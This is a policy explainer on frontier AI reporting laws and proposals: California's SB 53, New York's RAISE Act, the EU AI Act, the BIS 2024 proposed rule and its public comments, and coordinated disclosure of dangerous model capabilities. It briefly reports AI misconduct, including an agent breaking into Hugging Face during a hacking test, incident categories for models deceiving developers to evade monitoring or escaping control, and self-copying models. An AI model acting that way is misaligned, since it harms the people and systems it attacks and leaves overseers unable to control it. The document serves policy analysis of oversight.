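# Third-party evaluators, civil society and public bodies in reporting on frontier AI models and compute clusters

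## Who must report on AI models and compute clusters today

Reporting regimes for frontier AI are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to tell a government office about them, mainly what dangers they have found and what has gone wrong. The European Union's requirements began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's start on 1 January 2027. All three apply to the developer, the company that trains the model. The United States federal government had a wider scheme for about fifteen months, which also covered the owners of very large computing facilities, but it has had none since January 2025.

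Others besides developers learn about frontier AI models. Outside firms test them before release, academics and campaigners probe them afterwards, and government laboratories do some of both. How far the law should involve these groups, as senders or readers of reports, depends a good deal on what it already requires developers to report.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and New York, and 10^25 in the EU.

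A compute cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one training run. Its size is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations a run uses. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve well under the theoretical rate, so a month is a better guess.

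A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or audits its safety practices, usually under contract. A civil society group is a non-profit, academic or campaigning organisation that neither develops frontier models nor belongs to government. A public body is a government department, regulator, public laboratory or state-run institute.

### Duty, permission and access

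Calls to "include" outsiders in reporting can mean giving them a duty to report, permission to report, or access to reports. A duty to report is a legal obligation to send specified information to a public body. Permission means that someone without that duty can report through an official channel. Access means being able to read what others have filed. A law can create any one of these without the others. For example, an evaluator with a duty to report might never see what the developer filed about the same model, and a university group that could read every filing might have no official way to submit information itself.

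The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and allows members of the public to report them through the same office. Access to the filed reports is narrow because the statute exempts them from California's public records law.

### California

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

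Both tiers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours, and must go to whichever authority suits the case, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, and in effect the model itself), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
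- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct by the model or its escape from control;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

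The list is narrower than it looks, because copying a frontier model's weights without permission would not trigger the first item if nobody was hurt. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its September analysis of the bill, lists the narrowing of certain incident categories to those that actually result in harm among the late concessions to opponents. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

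In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). SB 53 probably did not require a report of the break-in alone. The incidents that leading labs had disclosed by November included no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That leaves the law's deception category. A lawyer could argue that it applied if the agent hid its actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

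Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, even if no accident has occurred. A company can use a model internally before releasing it to customers, so the state may first learn of a problem from these summaries. The developer may choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer notifies the office in writing. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, as the Assembly committee noted, but the final law makes them confidential.

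Large developers must also publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much third-party evaluators were involved. Most readers outside government will see only these documents, not what developers report to the state.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) copies much of the wording of California's law, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and the four kinds of critical safety incident.

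The main difference is the reporting deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting either when it decides that one has occurred or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its own conclusion. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The RAISE Act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with that office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts. The company must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Developers must also submit the quarterly summary on internal use, but under this Act the office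 must agree to any other schedule.

New York's RAISE Act exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that runs a shared computing facility for New York research institutions. The final version dropped the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

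### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies its strictest model rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this class once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models. A provider, the Act's term for a developer, must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. Neither American state has quite the same requirement, and New York's identifies companies that work on frontier models rather than particular models.

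Providers must then test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The threshold for a serious incident is far lower than California's 50 casualties. One death qualifies, as does serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

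The EU AI Act sets no deadline in days for model providers to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

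The EU also allows, but does not require, two outside groups to raise concerns formally. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and companies that build products on someone else's model can lodge complaints.

### The missing federal duty in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model and from owners of clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and nothing has replaced it. The rule Commerce proposed to make the reports routine never took effect. On 2 December 2026, Keith, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,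 still described states as legislating "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

None of the White House's actions on AI in the autumn of 2026 created a duty to report on models or compute clusters. On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, and a June order had already set up government scrutiny of models before release. Both are voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Another executive order, also dated 29 September, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" but imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The closest step towards a duty is a task force's charter, which proposes to examine whether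 AI laboratories should have to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to media reports cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days to submit its findings.

Congress has several proposals in hand, and most would leave the reporting with developers:

- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers developers training above 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) sets out. One of its two authors, Representative Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting, according to a Politico account that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarise in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
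- The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would send incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It leaves out incidents that occur during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast observed that the Hugging Face breach, which came two days before the bill in OpenAI's disclosure, began inside just such a test.
- The SAFE AI Act would make incident reporting mandatory for frontier labs, but so far exists only as an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced on 19 November.
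- Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, has circulated a private draft under which registered outside evaluators would have to report imminent risks to Commerce within 72 hours, as Baker Botts described it.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and both parties have shown interest in AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any such laws uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

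### Compute clusters

Now that the federal order is gone, none of the safety regimes above requires a company to report on a compute cluster just because it owns one. These regimes impose duties on a cluster owner that trains its own frontier model, because it is a developer, but not on one that only rents chips to others.

American export controls come closest to a reporting requirement for compute clusters, but they serve another purpose. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of a chip's computing power. TechCrunch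 put this at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 750 of them at full speed would need about four years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers quite small facilities, but only if they serve companies from the listed countries.

The Commerce Department expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those records could show who rents the computing power but would not show what customers train with it.

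### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Who must report | On what | To whom | How fast | Formal part for anyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | Critical safety incidents; risk from internal use (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; summaries every three months | The public may report incidents |
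| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, with academic exemptions | As in California, plus a company disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; summaries every three months | The public may report incidents |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model's existence; serious incidents | European Commission and its AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Two weeks for notification; incidents "without undue delay" | Scientific panel may send alerts; companies building on a model may complain |
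| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Formerly developers and owners of large clusters | Formerly training, security, test results and cluster size | Formerly the Commerce Department | No current deadline | None |
| US export rule (in force; not a safety regime) | Exporters of advanced chips | Licence applications; some exempt sales to US-headquartered buyers | Commerce Department | Licence needed before export | Data centres supply customer checks to exporters |

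### Who decides whether to report

Legislators have a sound reason for starting with developers, because a regime that relied on outsiders alone would miss most of what matters. Only the developer can reliably add up the operations in a training run and all the fine-tuning that followed. It has the logs that would show a model evading its monitors, and it alone sees how staff use a model before release. An evaluator sees the version that the developer provides, for as long as the contract allows. The California Legislature seems to have recognised this difficulty. It told the state's Department of Technology, in its annual review of the definitions, to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

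The developer makes nearly every judgement a report depends on. It decides whether its model crosses the compute threshold and whether an event fits one of the four incident categories. In California it also determines the date of discovery, which sets the reporting deadline. Filing a report may lead to an investigation, a lawsuit or a delayed release. The penalty for failing to file one in California is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states these fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company whose model exceeds 10^26 operations must report incidents but doesn't face these fines if it fails to.

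However, California protects certain employees who go to the authorities, and both states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies also disclose information that the law may not require, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face breach. One such disclosure is little evidence of how often companies stay silent, and outsiders cannot count the incidents that a developer chooses not to report.

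The last column of the table lists permissions but no duties to report on safety, so the party with the most to lose from a report usually decides whether anyone makes it. In the two American states, the offices that receive reports must review those from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

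## The 2024 US reporting proposal and the call to widen it

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order. This was the closest the United States came to a permanent federal reporting duty for frontier AI. BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) and took comments until 11 October.

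The proposed rule placed reporting duties on developers and on owners of large clusters. During the comment period, several groups asked BIS to hear from employees and outsiders as well, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made wider participation the focus of its comment. They all suggested changes to a specific text with its own deadlines and legal basis, so it is possible to work out how their ideas would have fitted into it.

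### What the rule would have required

A company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations. It would also have had to report acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. The link speed matters because machines can share a training run only if they exchange data quickly. It takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to reach the threshold for a cluster's peak speed.

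The timetable ran as follows:

- On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, the company emails BIS about any such activity, including anything it plans for the next six months.
- BIS replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
- If a notice or an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to send a fuller one, and BIS can keep sending it back.
- If the answers raise further questions, the company has seven days to respond, though it can ask for longer.
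- A company with nothing more to report confirms this every quarter, and can stop after seven quarters in a row.

BIS's questions had to cover four topics:

- training that the company was doing or planning, and how it protected that training from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company did in response;
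- anything else that bore on the safety and reliability of the models or on national security.

BIS could add other questions as it saw fit. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, called these powers "extremely broad and flexible". The rule would have let BIS request information, but it would not have required any company to run a test or delay a release. A company that failed to notify BIS risked a demand for the information and possibly criminal prosecution, according to an Arnold & Porter alert on Mondaq.

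The duty to report clusters would have applied to any American owner, whether or not it trained models itself. An owner that only rented out its chips would still have had to report to BIS the facts that the executive order listed for clusters: the existence, location and computing power of each.

The rule defined "company" to include academic institutions, research centres and any other organised group, as well as businesses. A university that trained a model above the threshold would have had to report it, whereas New York now exempts academic research.

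Even so, this definition did not cover people who test or study other organisations' models. A university laboratory that had trained no models and owned no large cluster would have had nothing to file, even if it found that a company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS would have learned of the finding only if the company knew about it and included it in its answer on red-team tests.

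### A training run between two notices

A cluster at the threshold needs 11.6 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of its peak. The notices were about 91 days apart, which left time for three 29-day runs in a row.

A planned run should still have appeared in advance, because each notice covered the next six months. The delay arises when a company decides on a run just after filing. For example, a company could file on 15 April, decide on an extra run on 18 April, start it on 20 April and finish on 19 May. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, 57 days after the run ended. If BIS sent its questions that day, the answers would be due on 14 August. The government could therefore receive the first red-team results 87 days after the model was complete, and the company could have released the model by then.

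This is probably rare, because runs of this size need months of preparation and few companies would start one on a few days' notice. A more likely gap is that a properly announced run may produce a model with an ability nobody predicted, which a forecast of training activity cannot include. The rule also did not require companies to report incidents. OpenAI would not have had to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face, as the victim, would have had no official way to report it under the rule.

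The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, made a similar calculation in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It suggested that a cluster threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate. Such a cluster would take 116 days at full speed, or roughly a quarter, to reach 10^26 operations. The institute also pointed out that a cluster at BIS's threshold could train a biological model within the scope of the executive order in 1,000 seconds. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

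Under a lower threshold, BIS would have learned about more clusters, including some with only about 10,000 H100s. This would not have closed the time gap, because the largest clusters would have been just as fast. Closing that gap requires someone to report when something happens, regardless of the date.

### Who else could send a report

IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS open a voluntary reporting channel for individual employees and third parties, and accept reports outside the quarterly schedule. It also recommended that BIS bring many kinds of organisation together to write the reporting standards, and share safety-critical information with others who could use it.

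Two other groups wanted a channel for employees to report directly to BIS. The Future of Life Institute argued that a company's own researchers are the most likely to encounter a dangerous capability first, and that they may fear reprisals if they raise it internally. The argument applies even to honest companies, because researchers can reasonably disagree about what a test result means, and a company will tend to report the reading that suits its plans. The channel would let an employee who reads the result differently tell BIS.

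Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a more detailed scheme. Staff would write to the same mailbox that companies used for their notices. Each company would have to confirm to BIS that it had told its staff about the channel and that its non-disclosure agreements did not prevent them from using it. BIS would also interview employees every quarter, choosing them itself from a staff list to hear from several teams. The interviews would have an advantage over any voluntary channel because they wouldn't depend on employees coming forward.

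IAPS went further than both by including third parties. Employees are better placed to show that a company's report is false or incomplete, because they can compare it with what they have seen inside. Third parties are more useful for finding problems the company has missed. They see less of the model, but they may have skills the company lacks, such as experience with dangerous pathogens, and they don't rely on it for a salary, though it may pay them fees.

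The Future of Life Institute suggested another way to get outside testers' findings to BIS, by requiring developers to report more. Red-team reports would include the raw data, any odd results and an anonymous profile of each tester, covering expertise and financial ties. In its example, 100 biologists test whether a model helps with making a weapon. On average they find a 10% advantage over other methods, but ten of them find 20% and another ten find none. A company that reported only the average would conceal the 20% findings, which matter most because one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe.

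This would have been an improvement, and it needed no new channel. But the developer would still have chosen the testers and compiled the file. BIS could not have checked whether the file included a tester's worst result unless the tester could write to BIS separately.

Trade groups were less enthusiastic about outside testers. SIIA (2024), the association of software and information companies, asked BIS to base its questions on the role external evaluators actually play. It called their work highly valuable but said they could not usually judge whether a model was suitable for release. That may well be right, and it is a good reason not to give evaluators a veto, but it is a much weaker reason to stop them from reporting a particular finding, since they can do that without judging the model as a whole.

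### Urgent reports and the quarterly schedule

The commenters disagreed most clearly about timing. Two more business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, sent comments similar to SIIA's.

| Commenter | Routine notices | Sudden developments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS | An amended schedule | Ad hoc reports when BIS asks for them |
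| Future of Life Institute | Quarterly, with an overview of safety and security measures | Within a week of discovering an unforeseen dangerous capability |
| Palisade Research | Quarterly | Within five days of a major advance that poses an imminent security risk |
| CCIA | Every six or twelve months, with 60 days to answer questions | No added duty |
| SIIA | Every six or twelve months | No added duty |
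| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Every twelve months | No added duty |

Annual notices would have weakened the rule more than the business groups acknowledged. Each notice covered only the next six months, so a company filing once a year would not have forecast the other six. Notices every six months would have covered the year with no overlap. Under the quarterly schedule, a training run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices. BIS could have extended the forecast to twelve months, but plans that far out are less reliable.

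The frequency of routine notices matters less if companies report urgent developments separately. BIS could have accepted two notices a year, which Bullock says Anthropic also requested, in return for a duty to report sudden developments within a week. None of the business groups proposed this exchange, though their comments are consistent with it.

An urgent reporting duty on developers has the same weakness as the state laws, because the company decides when it has discovered something and whether it was "unforeseen". IAPS's two ideas would work together, since a tip from an evaluator would give BIS a reason to request an ad hoc report, and the company would then have to answer a specific question. Under the proposed text, BIS would ask its questions after a company gave notice, so a tip that arrived in May would have had no obvious place in the procedure until July.

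### Who would write the questions, and who would read the answers

Nearly all commenters wanted outside input on the questionnaire. CCIA asked BIS to consult openly on it and to work closely with industry on the whole process, especially with companies likely to exceed the thresholds. SIIA wanted BIS to consult industry on later revisions, since the benchmarks in use would change and companies could learn to game them. IAPS wanted a process that included many kinds of participants.

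There is a practical case for the wider group. Developers know which questions they can answer and at what cost, but they have little reason to suggest questions that would embarrass them. An evaluator who has seen several companies' models is more likely to know what a vague answer conceals. Palisade Research also suggested a short, plain-language summary form listing the facts most important for defence, which would have helped readers without technical training.

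IAPS's fourth recommendation covered how BIS would share reports after receiving them. BIS would first write criteria for which organisations should receive which information. It could then tag groups of related reports to go to a particular recipient for a set period, instead of deciding on each report separately. The most ambitious version would have made BIS a clearing house for safety and security information.

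Business groups and OpenAI instead sought limits on who could see the information and how it could be used. The proposal already promised to treat companies' submissions as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Bullock recounts that OpenAI asked BIS to use the information only to ensure and verify the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

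A freedom-of-information exemption is compatible with the sharing IAPS wanted. It would keep a report from a journalist or a competitor but still allow BIS to send it to, say, a cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's request is harder to reconcile with sharing, because a recipient might want the report for another purpose, such as preparing hospitals for a biological attack.

Commenters on both sides agreed that companies should not submit reports by email. SIIA explained that if a company encrypted an attachment and sent the password in a second email, anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal like one the US cybersecurity agency already ran. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, proposed an encrypted file-sharing platform.

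Under Palisade Research's plan, employees would use the same mailbox, but ordinary email identifies its sender unless the sender takes steps to hide their identity, so it is a poor channel for anonymous reports. An outside finder's report might also explain how to get a model to do something dangerous, and an unsecured inbox full of such methods would itself be a target.

### Burden and thresholds

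BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about 83 per quarterly report. Split among five, it would be 1,000 hours each, so 333 is closer to the least that BIS expected of any company, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce took it to be the most.

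All three business groups said the estimate was too low, citing their members' experience, but none gave its own figure. The Chamber said reporting would take time from a company's computing, modelling, testing, forecasting and legal teams, and that technical experts are scarce.

Even if BIS underestimated the reporting time by a factor of ten, each of the 15 companies would spend about 3,300 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees. A company that can afford 100,000 advanced chips can afford that, and the Center for AI Policy judged the cost minimal compared with that of training large models. The objection about burden therefore seems weak for developers.

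The concern about burden applies more strongly to BIS than to developers, on whom a voluntary channel would place little burden. CCIA warned that quarterly reports would leave the bureau with large amounts of material to review quickly, and SIIA thought the volume could reduce the value of what BIS collected. Opening a channel to outsiders would add to that volume. Members of the public would send whatever worries them instead of answering set questions as companies do, so the office receiving the reports would need money and expert staff to separate the serious ones from the rest.

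The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) objected to the rule's compute thresholds and called for thresholds based on performance. The center, part of a technology policy think tank, argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more, and the rule would miss such a model.

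It was right about the flaw, but its remedy would not have worked for this rule because BIS wanted notice before training began, when a company knows roughly how much compute it will use but not how well the model will perform. Performance could sensibly govern reports made after training. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an "interim and evolving threshold".

A voluntary channel would also have partly addressed the objection. An outsider who found a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^25 operations could have reported it to BIS, even though the developer had no duty to do so. None of the commenters seems to have emphasized this, but it may be the best argument for IAPS's first recommendation. A voluntary channel doesn't need a compute threshold, which has to exclude most models to keep a mandatory reporting duty manageable.

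The Center for Data Innovation also raised a problem with open-source models. Contributors in several countries may develop one informally, and it may be unclear who "owns" or "possesses" its weights, which would leave BIS unsure whom to question. The problem was mostly theoretical in 2024, when, by BIS's own account, all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. It could matter later, and here too independent testers might be able to tell the government more than anyone with a formal duty to report.

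### Whether the Defense Production Act could support outside reports

BIS based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from "any person", as necessary or appropriate to carry out the Act. On its face, that wording would let BIS demand a report from an evaluator as well as from a manufacturer or developer.

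A voluntary channel hardly needs such a power, since people can write to a government office whether or not a statute provides for it. BIS already takes tips from the public about breaches of export rules and plans to add questions to its online form to help it sort the tips, according to PRIA's *Report Export Rule Breakers*, a summary of a recent official notice.

A report's legal basis matters more for its confidentiality. The proposal promised confidentiality for all information submitted "under this rule". If BIS had written a voluntary channel into the rule, that promise would presumably have covered outsiders' reports. It would have applied less clearly to an unsolicited email.

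A power to obtain information doesn't by itself stop an employer from dismissing the person who supplied it, or a developer from suing an evaluator for breach of contract. Palisade Research asked for a ban on retaliation but said that an anonymous channel would still be valuable if BIS could not provide such a ban. A compulsory request might serve some evaluators better than a voluntary channel, because a person who answers a lawful demand is probably safer from a contract claim than one who volunteers information.

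Section 705 also limits the subject matter of reports. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, so a report about biological weapons or attacks on power grids would qualify. But many civil society groups work on discrimination, privacy or harm to consumers, and BIS would have struggled to explain how reports on those subjects helped it administer the Act.

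Critics disputed whether the Act authorized even the duties on developers. The government had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry (including one of artificial intelligence in 1994), whereas the proposed reports would have continued indefinitely. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment that the Act was an emergency law and unsuitable for this purpose. President George H.W. Bush had similarly objected in 1992 to collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime.

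Bullock thought the legal objection would fail, because nothing in the Act requires surveys to be one-off and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from arms production. He also thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because only a company subject to the rule could easily bring one, and the leading laboratories that commented had accepted mandatory reporting in principle. This second argument would not have held if BIS had also forced evaluators or universities to report, since they could then have sued in their own right. A voluntary channel for them was therefore legally safer. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled the legal question for developers and could also have protected outsiders who reported.

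### What became of the rule

BIS never put the rule into effect. Bullock had expected an amended version soon unless the next administration changed course, and President Trump revoked the underlying executive order on his first day back in office. The mandatory survey BIS sent to selected AI companies on 26 January 2024 appears to have been the only round of compulsory reporting under the order.

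The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not alter section 705, because only Congress can change a statute. Another administration could propose a similar rule without new AI legislation, provided that section 705 is still in force. That depends on Congress, which has to renew the Act periodically.

The reporting proposal is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, another BIS rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of models above a certain compute threshold, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS began to rescind it on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The executive order behind the reporting proposal had been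 revoked almost four months earlier.

An agency normally responds to comments when it issues a final rule, so BIS never had to accept or reject IAPS's proposals. California came close to the first recommendation a year later, when SB 53 allowed members of the public to report critical safety incidents. But an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability before anyone has used it may have nothing that the law counts as a critical safety incident.

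## How an outside report would reach someone who can act

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for handling a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused. IAPS published it in June 2024, three months before BIS proposed its rule. The paper draws on interviews with 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and covers only American companies, law and agencies.

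A dual-use capability is a model ability that could seriously threaten security or public safety and may also serve defence. One example is finding unknown software flaws, which an attacker can exploit and the software's owner can fix.

In the plan, the finder is whoever first identifies the capability, such as a developer's employee, a contracted evaluator, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The clearing house, which O'Brien's group calls the coordinator, is an office that receives reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them on. A defender is an organisation that can reduce the harm, such as a cybersecurity agency, the developer itself or a company that sells made-to-order DNA.

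Outside reports are meant to give defenders time to act before hostile actors both learn of a dangerous capability and get hold of a model that has it. Researchers who don't know whom to tell are more likely to post a discovery online, which alerts attackers at the same time as defenders, or to tell no one. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for accidents, the National Response Center, so callers needn't know which agency is responsible. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), the center sends pollution cases to the Environmental Protection Agency and rail accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration.

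### From finding to response

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test an unreleased model. The evaluator finds that the model, with little human help, can discover unknown flaws in the control software of water and power companies and write working attacks that exploit them. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar case in which the developer makes the discovery. If the evaluator made it instead, their plan would run roughly as follows.

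The evaluator fills in a secure online form and tells the developer at the same time. The developer can then restrict the model at once, but it can't decide whether the government is told. O'Brien's group is not quite consistent about this. In another of its examples, academic researchers elicit a dangerous ability from a biological design tool, tell the developer, and go to the clearing house only if the developer fails to report. That would give the developer time to dispute the result, and the group acknowledges that there is no clear way to settle disagreements between evaluators and developers about how serious a finding is.

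Staff at the clearing house check that the report is complete and in the right category, since a biological finding filed as a cyber one would go to the wrong agency. They don't repeat the test at this stage. Companies, established evaluators and known experts could have an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue.

The staff would then rank the report on a scale like the one CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. CISA sorts flaws by the response they need, from "Track" to "Act". The evaluator's finding would probably count as "Act", because an attack could cut off water or power and would take little skill. A slightly better result on a familiar hacking test might only be "Track". The clearing house should still keep such reports, because several of the experts warned that small gains can add up to a serious threat without any one of them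 causing alarm.

Next, the clearing house sends the report to a standing working group for that kind of risk. CISA would lead the group on cyberattacks, and the Department of Health and Human Services would lead the one on biological weapons. The clearing house itself would lead on capabilities that don't clearly fall to any existing agency, such as a model's ability to copy itself and act without human control.

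CISA would then carry out the government's first test of the claim by repeating or auditing the evaluator's work, perhaps with help from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. This is probably the most expensive step, and it requires access to the same version of the model. If the finding holds up and hundreds of lives or more are at risk, the working group would alert the president and the National Security Council.

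Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model's weights and limits its release. Over the following months, agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that the owners can fix them. In the group's example, a hostile state builds an equally capable model a year later, attacks, and achieves almost nothing. That ending is optimistic because, although a capable model might find the flaws quickly, thousands of separate utilities would have to install the fixes within the year.

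### What the plan borrows from software security

The plan adapts coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, the maker writes a patch, and the details become public afterwards. If the researcher can't reach the maker, or the flaw affects many products, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help.

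O'Brien and colleagues would keep the private warning and the coordinator. They also want AI developers to receive outside reports the way software companies do. Each developer would publish a policy for outside researchers who find dangerous capabilities, employ people to assess their reports, and state how long a reply will take. A researcher who expects an answer within two weeks, for example, has less reason to give up and publish the finding.

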